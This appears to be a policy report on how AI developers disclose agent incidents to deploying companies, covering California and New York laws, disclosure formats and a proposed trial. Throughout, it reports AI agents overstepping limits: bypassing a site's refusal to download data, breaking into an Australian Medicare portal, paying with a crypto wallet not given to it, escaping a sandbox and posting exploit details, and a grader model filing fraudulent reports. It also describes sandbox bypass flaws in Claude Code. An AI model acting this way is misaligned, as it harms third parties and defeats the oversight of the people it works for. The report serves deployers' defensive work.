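California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DWT's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). When a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a transparency report listing the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on them and a way to contact the company. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law allows developers to put all of this in a system card, according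 to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A few pages would probably be enough, so the law doesn't guarantee a report of similar length to the 319-page card that Anthropic published in June.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Developers also have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. An incident qualifies if it involves death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that wipes a customer's database would almost never qualify, so the developer wouldn't have to report it to the state or to other customers.

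California exempts the incident reports from public records requests. From 2027 the office will send the governor and legislature an annual report on them, but it will anonymise and combine the information, so a deployer probably won't be able to tell which model an incident involved.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page. The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and will be exempt from public disclosure. The most promising clause for deployers lets the office consider further publication rules, including rules on publishing information after a critical incident.

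The federal government may challenge both state laws. On 11 December 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

| Rules | Customers | Regulators | The public | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Integration details, capabilities and limitations (only if they build on the model) | Technical documentation and test results, on request | Summary of training data | August 2025 |
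| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Standard form, and answers to questions within 14 days | Full safety report, and incident reports in 2 to 15 days | Summary of the safety report, if necessary | – |
| California SB 53 | Nothing beyond what the public gets | Incident reports in 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | Safety framework and transparency report | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Nothing beyond what the public gets | Incident reports in 72 hours, and summaries of risks from internal use | Safety framework and transparency report | January 2027 |

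Developers have good reason to tell regulators more than they tell customers. A regulator can keep a secret, but a document sent to thousands of companies would soon reach attackers, who could learn from it how a model got around a restriction. Deployers rarely need that detail. Anthropic published most of what they do need to know about Mythos Preview without explaining how to reproduce the escape.

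### What developers publish anyway

Developers often publish more than these rules require. For example, none of the rules clearly required Anthropic to publish its April warning about work that is hard to undo. But Anthropic put the warning among descriptions of the model's worst behaviour, where someone looking for instructions might miss it.

OpenAI set up a web page for individual cases of misbehaviour after the Hugging Face incident, but it promised formal rules for these disclosures only after outsiders found a case it had not disclosed. OpenAI's agents had been writing to outside websites, and on 4 September researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 of their posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)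 reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. By 16 September it had published its first six reports under the framework and was introducing a process for staff to raise safety issues internally, according to Fried and Sabin.

By 16 October the page listed 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI discovered and disclosed them only months later. In the latest, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models' work tried to submit fraudulent reports of what it had found.

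Some of the cases would help a deployer set controls. In one that OpenAI rated critical, an internal model tried to get hospital bed data from a government website. The site refused the request, but the model bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of data, although doubts about whether this was ethical had appeared repeatedly in its written reasoning. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct. A company that runs research agents could learn from this to raise an alert when an outside site refuses an agent's request. If it uses a second model to review the agent's work, that model should also check how the agent got its answer.

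In another case, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. Its reasoning was that the wallet's details were public and the funds "effectively abandoned". This case is more directly relevant to customers because OpenAI sells a model from that family. It is a reason to require a person's approval for payments and to block agents from using any credentials they find. The model made the payment on 26 June. OpenAI discovered it in September and published it in mid-October, so customers running similar agents went more than three months without the warning.

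A deployer can't use the series to estimate how common such behaviour is, because it lists cases without a total to compare them with. A company that compared developers by the number of cases they disclose would also penalise those that look hardest and publish most.

### Eighty-three days

The best-documented delay involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages presented to the Australian parliament.

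On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or personal information.

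OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days after that. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. The prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

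A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. The European Code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. If a limit like that had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, more than three weeks before it sent the email. But under the Code, the report would have gone to the AI Office, not to Canberra or OpenAI's customers. The American deadlines probably wouldn't have applied to such a breach even if both laws had been in force, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below a billion dollars.

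Shortening the first 54 days would have required better monitoring, because a deadline that starts with discovery would not yet have applied. OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all traffic from evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It has also blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, Forlini reports.

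OpenAI had some reason not to announce the breach immediately. Announcing it before the agency had fixed the portal could have invited other attackers, and the tabled messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI would go public before they were ready. That justifies telling the agency first, but it is a weaker reason for keeping customers waiting. OpenAI could have warned them, without identifying either site, that a research agent had broken into a website after another site refused it.

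### Models that never go on sale

The agent in the Medicare breach was internal, so a deployer would want to know how closely it resembled the models on sale. OpenAI's public summary of the Hugging Face incident leaves a similar question open. OpenAI describes the research model mainly responsible as "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol", but models of the same size can have very different safety training.

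A 2026 proposal would help here. Charnock and colleagues argue that California's law and the European Code both touch on models that developers use internally, but that neither specifies what developers should disclose about them. They suggest questions in four areas:

- **Capabilities.** Is the internal model a variant of one that the company sells, and how do their abilities differ?
- **Usage.** What tasks does it do, and does it work for minutes, hours or days without a person steering it?
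- **Safety mitigations.** What monitoring is in place, and has the developer tested whether the model can fool it?
- **Governance.** Which uses does the developer forbid, who has access, and how does it respond to worrying behaviour?

The question about related models would be the most useful to a deployer. If an internal model that misbehaved is closely related to a product, the company using that product has more reason to tighten its controls. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the answer could reveal a developer's plans to competitors, so they suggest giving it to auditors and regulators first and publishing it after a short delay. More generally, they want high-level summaries for the public and the sensitive details for regulators and trusted outsiders. Deployers would be in much the same position as under the existing rules, but the public summaries would contain more of what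 they need.

The proposal might also have missed the Medicare agent, because it covers models that do privileged work inside a developer, such as AI research or maintaining important infrastructure. OpenAI found the breach among its evaluation and training runs, which suggests that the agent was being trained or tested rather than doing such work.

### What a contract can add

The laws give deployers little they can enforce themselves. New York's law, for example, creates no private right of action, so a customer can't use it to sue a developer that fails to report. A customer with enough bargaining power can fill some of the gaps by contract. Nelson Mullins has suggested starting the notice period when the supplier learns of a problem. The Medicare case shows why the notice clause should also name a security contact at the customer, since a prompt warning does little good if it goes to an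 inbox nobody monitors.

Deciding which incidents the clause should cover is harder. If it covers only incidents in the customer's own account, the customer won't hear about a related model that broke into someone else's website. If it covers every incident in the developer's tests, the developer will probably refuse, and the customer would struggle to read all the notices. One compromise is to cover incidents that the developer rates as critical and that involve the customer's model or a closely related one. OpenAI gave that rating to two of the four cases it published in mid-October, but not to the cryptocurrency payment, so a company whose agents handle money would want a broader clause.

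Customers can also ask for documents that the developer already has to prepare. Under the European Code, each update to the safety report includes a log of what changed and why. Customers could use a version of that log without the trade secrets to decide when to review their settings, and producing it would take the developer little extra work.

A company that buys finished software has no direct right to the developer's documentation, but its supplier may have one. The company's contract with the supplier could require the supplier to put the company's questions to the developer and pass on the answers. Article 53 places confidentiality restrictions on what recipients can do with information they obtain under it, so the supplier should get the developer's permission to share the answers before promising them to anyone.

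## Which disclosure formats would help deployers most?

A developer that wants to warn its customers, or has promised to in a contract, still has to choose a format for the warning. Other fields have used short standard formats for years, and researchers have tested some of them. Five formats are worth comparing: the hazard-aware system card, the software security advisory, the audit report that lists the customer's duties, the incident-database record and the fact box for medicines. None covers all ten facts that a deployer needs to set its controls. The best option is probably a one-page notice that combines parts of several formats.

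### Hazard-aware system cards

Sidhpurwala and colleagues proposed this format in 2025 because few system cards record the problems developers find and fix after release. Their version has three essential parts. A blueprint describes the whole system, including the software around the model and the exact model versions. A hazard log lists the possible harms the developer found before release, how likely each one is for a given input, and the safeguards against it. The third part lists the security flaws and safety hazards the developer has fixed in the current version.

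Each hazard gets an identifier, such as ASH-2025-0142 (ASH is short for "AI Safety Hazard"). In the paper's hypothetical example, users trick a health chatbot into giving dangerous medical advice. The developer assigns the hazard an identifier, strengthens a filter, changes the chatbot's standing instructions and publishes version 1.3 of the card with a dated note of the change. A company that had restricted the chatbot because of this hazard would know when to review the restriction.

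Software can read the card too. A company could automatically block any product whose card lists a hazard without a mitigation, which would help firms that run hundreds of AI products and have nobody to read the cards. But the software wouldn't check whether a listed mitigation works.

The format has two gaps for companies that run agents. Describing the agent's architecture is optional, and the hazard log has no severity rating. Sidhpurwala and colleagues left out the rating because they reason that nobody can judge a hazard's impact without knowing where a company uses the system. That is true, but a developer could still report whether the damage it saw was reversible.

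### Security advisories and their scores

When someone finds a flaw in software, the flaw usually gets a CVE ("Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures") number so that everyone can refer to it the same way. The advisory names the affected product and versions, and the version that fixes the flaw. Most advisories also give a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A company with a good list of its software can find out within minutes whether it needs to update.

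FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, stresses that the score measures severity, not risk. The base score describes the flaw itself and does not account for what a particular company keeps on the affected machine. Companies can adjust the score for their own circumstances, but critics say many use the unadjusted base score as a measure of risk.

*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes an analysis of about 132,000 scored flaws that found no clear correlation between how severe a flaw is and how likely attackers are to use it. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found little or no agreement among four scoring systems on 600 flaws in Microsoft products. Some disagreement is natural, because one system measures severity, another predicts attacks and a third recommends an action. But a security team that treats the scores as interchangeable will get contradictory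 priorities.

People also disagree when they use the same system. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they scored several common types of flaw inconsistently. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68% gave different severity ratings from before. That is a share of people, not of ratings. The researchers had planned for each person to score four flaws. If each rating had the same chance *q* of changing, independently of the others, then

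1 − (1 − *q*)⁴ = 0.68, so *q* ≈ 25%

So only about a quarter of the ratings may have changed. That is still a lot for CVSS, which is intended to give the same score whoever uses it. More experienced users would not necessarily do much better, because the inconsistencies had more to do with the scoring system than with its users. Although 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, 80% found it useful.

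Scores for an agent's behaviour would probably vary at least as much, because the damage depends heavily on what the agent can reach.

### A flaw that Claude Code's users could miss

CVE-2025-66479 is a flaw in sandbox-runtime, an Anthropic software package that Claude Code uses to limit what an agent can reach. In one configuration, the package did not properly enforce its network limits. Anthropic released a fix on 26 November 2025, and the CVE record appeared on 4 December. *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 1.8, or "low". GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) lists the fixed version of the package. Neither entry mentions Claude Code, so a company that searched them for that name would not have found the flaw.

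SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan complained about this. He said that most Claude Code users don't know the package by name, and that teams with the affected configuration could not have known that their sandbox had effectively been off. Besides installing the update, such a team had to check what its agents had sent out between 20 October, when the sandbox became generally available, and 26 November, and perhaps replace any credentials the agents could reach.

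Lyons (2026) reports in *Even Claude agrees*, an article in The Register, that Guan asked for a separate CVE number for Claude Code. Anthropic refused because "The root cause is in the library." This is a reasonable way to assign numbers, since many products may use the same package and separate numbers would cause confusion. But Anthropic could have kept the single number and still told Claude Code's users that the flaw affected them. Guan accepted that suppliers may differ on CVEs but insisted that "the advisory is a must".

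Lyons was writing mainly about a second flaw in the same sandbox, which got no CVE. Anthropic replied that it had found and fixed this flaw before Guan reported it, and that "Anyone can view" the public change to the code. Few deployers monitor code changes in a package they have never heard of. Anthropic and Guan also disagree on which version of Claude Code was the first safe one. Anthropic says it shipped the fix in 2.1.88, while Guan says the exposure lasted until 2.1.90. A standard advisory would have given customers an official first safe version.

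The severity score could also have misled a company that did find the record, because the base score of 1.8 is the same whether the company's agent holds no credentials or can change a live customer database.

### Audit reports that list the customer's share

In a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor describes a supplier's security controls and, in the fuller version, tests whether they worked over a period of months. These reports often list "complementary user entity controls", which the supplier assumes its customers will run themselves. A payroll service may secure its own servers, for example, but rely on each customer to close the accounts of employees who leave.

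AI developers could adopt this list without the rest of the audit. Anthropic runs the filters in Fable 5, but it can't back up a customer's database or decide which passwords a customer's agent holds. Deployers could turn a list of the developer's assumptions about backups, credentials and approvals almost directly into settings. The list would also show a company that runs the model in its own software which of the product's protections it has to replace.

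SOC 2 reports would be a poor way to pass on safety findings because they don't cover how a model behaves. A supplier can also shift blame to its customers by listing measures it assumes they will take, when few of them can afford to.

### Incident records

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* (2026) covers the Mythos sandbox test in three sentences. It states that an earlier version of the model was instructed to get around the network restrictions and contact a researcher. It also includes a detail missing from the seven April articles that described the test: according to Anthropic, the model did not access its weights or internal systems.

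The title is also better than the headlines because it mentions the posting of the exploit's details instead of the escape. In a note, the editors limit the entry to the posting because the escape and the email were requested. They link it to a similar case, in which OpenAI agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites 53 times. The link would help a company see that controls on what agents can publish matter for more than one developer's models.

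But the database created the entry on 30 July, 114 days after Anthropic published the card. By then Fable 5 had been on sale for weeks. The entry also doesn't mention that the patched sandbox held, and it leaves out Anthropic's advice to users.

The content of such records depends on who writes them. OECD's *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data* (2026), which has a machine-written summary, calls the two Claude Code flaws "critical". It also states that Anthropic patched them without public disclosure or advisories, although the first flaw had a public CVE record with a "low" rating. The two ratings are not directly comparable, because the OECD entry covers both flaws and the CVE covers only one. Still, a company that saw only one of these records would react very differently depending on which one it saw.

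### Fact boxes for medicines

Drug regulators had a similar problem with long documents. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes reviews that contain the trial data on a drug's benefits and harms, but they typically run to hundreds of pages. Advertisements are short but often misleading. One claimed that Lipitor cut the risk of stroke "by nearly half", when the difference was 1.3 percentage points over four years. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) describes a one-page table that shows how often each benefit and side effect occurred with and without the drug.

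They report several tests of the box. In a nationally representative randomised trial with 231 people, 68% of those who saw advertisements with fact boxes chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw standard advertisements. A later trial with 2,944 people added short explanations of what the evidence did not show. The explanation raised the share who chose a cholesterol drug that reduced heart attacks over one that only lowered cholesterol from 59% to 71%. It also raised the share who chose an older drug over an equally effective new one whose safety was less certain from 34% to 53%. These results suggest that a sentence about the limits of the evidence can change what people choose.

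Schwartz and Woloshin declare a conflict of interest because they co-founded and own shares in a company, Informulary. The heartburn trial varied both the information and the layout, so it can't show how much the table itself helped.

Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, gave 2,305 people in the UK the same facts about a flu vaccine or antibiotics for ear infections, either as a table or as text. Those who saw the table answered 79.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 69.7% for those who read the text. Six weeks later, the two groups' recall differed by only about two percentage points.

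The layout made no clear difference to whether people would recommend the treatment (63.4% with the table and 61.3% with the text). Neither treatment was clearly the right choice, so this doesn't show that the table failed, but it does mean that better understanding may not lead to different decisions. Even a clear table can also leave readers confused about the denominator. Of the 1,519 people who left comments, 7.9% wrote about the sample size, and many of these thought "out of 100" meant that the researchers had studied only 100 people.

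The box did well in trials but was slow to come into general use. By 2013 the FDA had said it needed at least three to five more years to decide. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reports that the FDA's patient guides still concentrate on risks and often leave out benefits, and that European leaflets also lack information on benefits.

### The formats compared

In the table, "yes" means the format has a regular place for the fact. The incident column describes entry 1613. The last column treats the drug as the model and the clinical trial as the test. The ratings are judgements, and a developer can always add more than the format requires.

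| Fact the deployer needs | Hazard-aware card | Security advisory | SOC 2 report | Incident record | Fact box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Product or test set-up | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Instructions given | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Access granted | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Safeguards on or off | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
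| Barriers that failed and held | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Rate and denominator | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Severity and reversibility | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| What the developer has fixed | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Advice to users | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |

The advisory is the best of the five formats for an ordinary software flaw, because there is usually a fix and the main question is who needs it. It works less well for a model's behaviour. Advisories rely on the affected version having the same flaw wherever a company installs it, but a model's behaviour changes with its setting. In Anthropic's re-runs, for example, a direct instruction from the operator was enough to stop Claude Opus 4.7 from acting against a real company. Listing Opus 4.7 as "affected" would be accurate but nearly useless unless the advisory also described the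 instructions and access that made the behaviour more or less likely.

The evidence from medicine has similar limits. Drugs also affect people differently, but a deployer can change a model's behavior by rewriting its instructions, while a drug stays the same whatever a hospital tells its staff. Developers replace their models every few months, so a notice is useful for much less time than a box about a drug that stays on the market for decades. People in the drug trials also chose between two products or decided on one treatment, whereas a security team sets many controls at once and knows far more about its own systems than the person who wrote the notice.

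AI notices may also need a field that notices about medicines don't, listing the earlier models that shaped a model. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card for open-weight models that would include this "heritage", such as any models whose outputs the developer used for training. A company could use it to judge whether a finding about one model might apply to another.

### A one-page notice for the Mythos finding

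The notice below borrows the list of affected products and fixes from the advisory, the list of the customer's controls from the SOC 2 report, and the requirement to give denominators from the fact box. It uses only information that was public in April 2026. The right-hand column marks what Anthropic's card leaves blank.

**Notice to companies running Claude agents, April 2026**

These controls are suggested here, not quoted from the card. You could patch your sandbox, check its settings and remove credentials that the agent doesn't need. You could also require a person's approval before the agent deletes anything important, pays anyone or publishes anything outside the company, and keep logs and backups where the agent can't change them.

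| Field | What the card reports | Left blank |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A simulated user told the model to escape a test sandbox and message a researcher, and it did both. It also posted details of its exploit on public websites, unasked. | – |
| Models | An early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6, which is on general sale, was more prone to unwanted actions but less capable. | Which early version |
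| Test set-up and access | The sandbox should have reached only a few online services. The model did not show that it could reach its own weights or Anthropic's internal systems. | How well Anthropic had patched and configured the sandbox |
| Safeguards | – | Which filters and monitoring were on |
| Barriers | This sandbox failed. In a separate test by outsiders, with a cap on how much text the model could process, a patched and properly configured one held. | Whether Anthropic has closed the hole in the first |
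| How often | One case | How many times Anthropic ran the test |
| Severity | Details of the exploit became public, which is hard to undo. | Whether any outsiders read them |
| Fixes | Anthropic considers the final model greatly improved, but it still took reckless shortcuts. | – |
| Anthropic's advice | Keep Mythos Preview away from work where a reckless act could do lasting damage. Claude Code's auto mode reduces the risk but does not remove it. | – |

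Anthropic was not writing a customer notice, so the blanks don't mean it was hiding anything, but some of them affect how a customer should protect itself. If the first sandbox was fully patched, a customer should rely less on patching and more on limiting what the agent could do after getting out. If it had an old, known hole, the customer should spend more of its budget on patching. A customer could send Anthropic the right-hand column as a list of questions.

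Anyone with access to the card, including a consultant or an industry body, could have written this notice, but only the developer can fill in the blanks.

### Objections to a standard notice

More detailed disclosures could help attackers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues reply that the open-source movement faced the same criticism, and that openness led to faster fixes and better security overall. They would publish the design and the general hazards but share exact exploits and filter settings only with trusted recipients. The comparison with open source is only partly convincing, because a developer can often patch a software flaw in days, whereas a model's tendency may last until the next round of training. But the sample notice would help an attacker very little, since it doesn't describe a method of attack. If naming the failed barrier would be dangerous, the developer could send customers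 the list of controls immediately and the rest of the notice after the fix.

Lawyers may worry that a customer who suffers a loss will use the notice as proof that the developer knew of the danger. Sidhpurwala and colleagues raise this problem too, but their answer deals only with attackers. A notice that repeats facts from a published card adds little new evidence against the developer. The list of customer controls carries more legal risk, because a customer might follow every item and still lose data. The developer can reduce that risk by stating that the list is a minimum and not a guarantee. Conversely, developers might use the list to avoid responsibility for their own models, so customers have a reason to negotiate over it before signing.

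A short form could also make weak evidence look exact. CVSS scores, for example, are given to a decimal place, which hides a lot of disagreement among the people who assign them. The sample notice therefore has no overall score and describes the damage in words. It reports "one case" and lists the number of tests as unknown, which is less impressive than a percentage but harder to misuse.

Notices go out of date quickly, as even ratings of ordinary software flaws do. One widely used forecast of which flaws attackers will exploit changed its scores for an average of 677 flaws a day, according to work reviewed in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*. Every notice should therefore carry a date, the model version and a link to any replacement. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want software to generate their cards, which would keep version numbers and filter settings current. Automatic generation would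 not have found the incident that Anthropic missed in July, so people would still have to investigate incidents and correct the notices.

The hardest objection to answer is that developers would choose what to include. Sidhpurwala and colleagues accept that the contents of their card depend on how open the developer wants to be. Developers would also number their own hazards until a central body exists, which they acknowledge could cause overlapping numbers and confusion. Fixed fields help a little, because an empty field is easier to notice than a missing paragraph in a 245-page card. But they don't help if the developer never writes a notice about an incident. The drug facts box relies on data that a regulator has already reviewed, and SOC 2 relies on an outside auditor. AI notices would need a similar check, such as an evaluator who compares a sample of them with the developer's internal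 records.

### A trial that measures settings

The drug trials measured what people understood and which drug they chose. A trial for deployers should measure which controls they choose, because a notice that deployers understand but don't act on would be wasted effort.

Researchers could recruit people who set controls for AI agents at work and randomly assign each of them to one of five documents about the Mythos finding:

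- the relevant pages of the card
- an incident record like entry 1613
- a security advisory
- the one-page notice as a table
- the same notice as ordinary text.

Comparing the last two groups would show whether the layout matters, as in the trial by Brick and colleagues. All participants would get 15 minutes.

They would then choose settings for two fictional companies. The first has a coding agent with internet access and a password to the live customer database. At the second, staff only chat with a model that can't reach any company systems. A good format should lead people to tighten the first company's controls and leave the second's mostly alone. Without the second company, a document that just frightened its readers could score best.

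The researchers could publish a fixed list of simulated actions in advance, such as 20 harmful ones and 20 legitimate ones, and run each participant's settings against it. Asking experts to grade the settings instead would bring back the disagreements that affect CVSS. The researchers would report separately how many harmful actions the settings stopped and how many legitimate ones they blocked. A participant would pass if their settings stopped at least 16 of the harmful actions at the first company and blocked no more than four of the legitimate ones at either company.

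Suppose half the people who read the card pages pass, and the researchers want to be able to detect an increase to 65% with the notice. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 167 people

Five groups would need about 835 people, and more if the researchers wanted to compare every pair of formats. If only 5% of those invited took part, as in the survey of people who reuse models from Hugging Face, the researchers would have to send about 16,700 invitations. They could save money by dropping the advisory and the incident record, which would leave three groups and about 500 people.

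A month later, participants could receive an update that the developer had fixed part of the problem. This would test whether they relax the right control, change nothing or relax too much.

People may take less care over a fictional company than over their own. A developer could check the results by sending its customers a real notice in randomly assigned layouts. Every layout would contain the same facts, so nobody would miss a warning. After 30 days, the developer could count how many customers had turned on an approval rule or narrowed an agent's access. Only the developer can see those settings, so an outside group should register the plan in advance and publish the result even if the notice made no difference.
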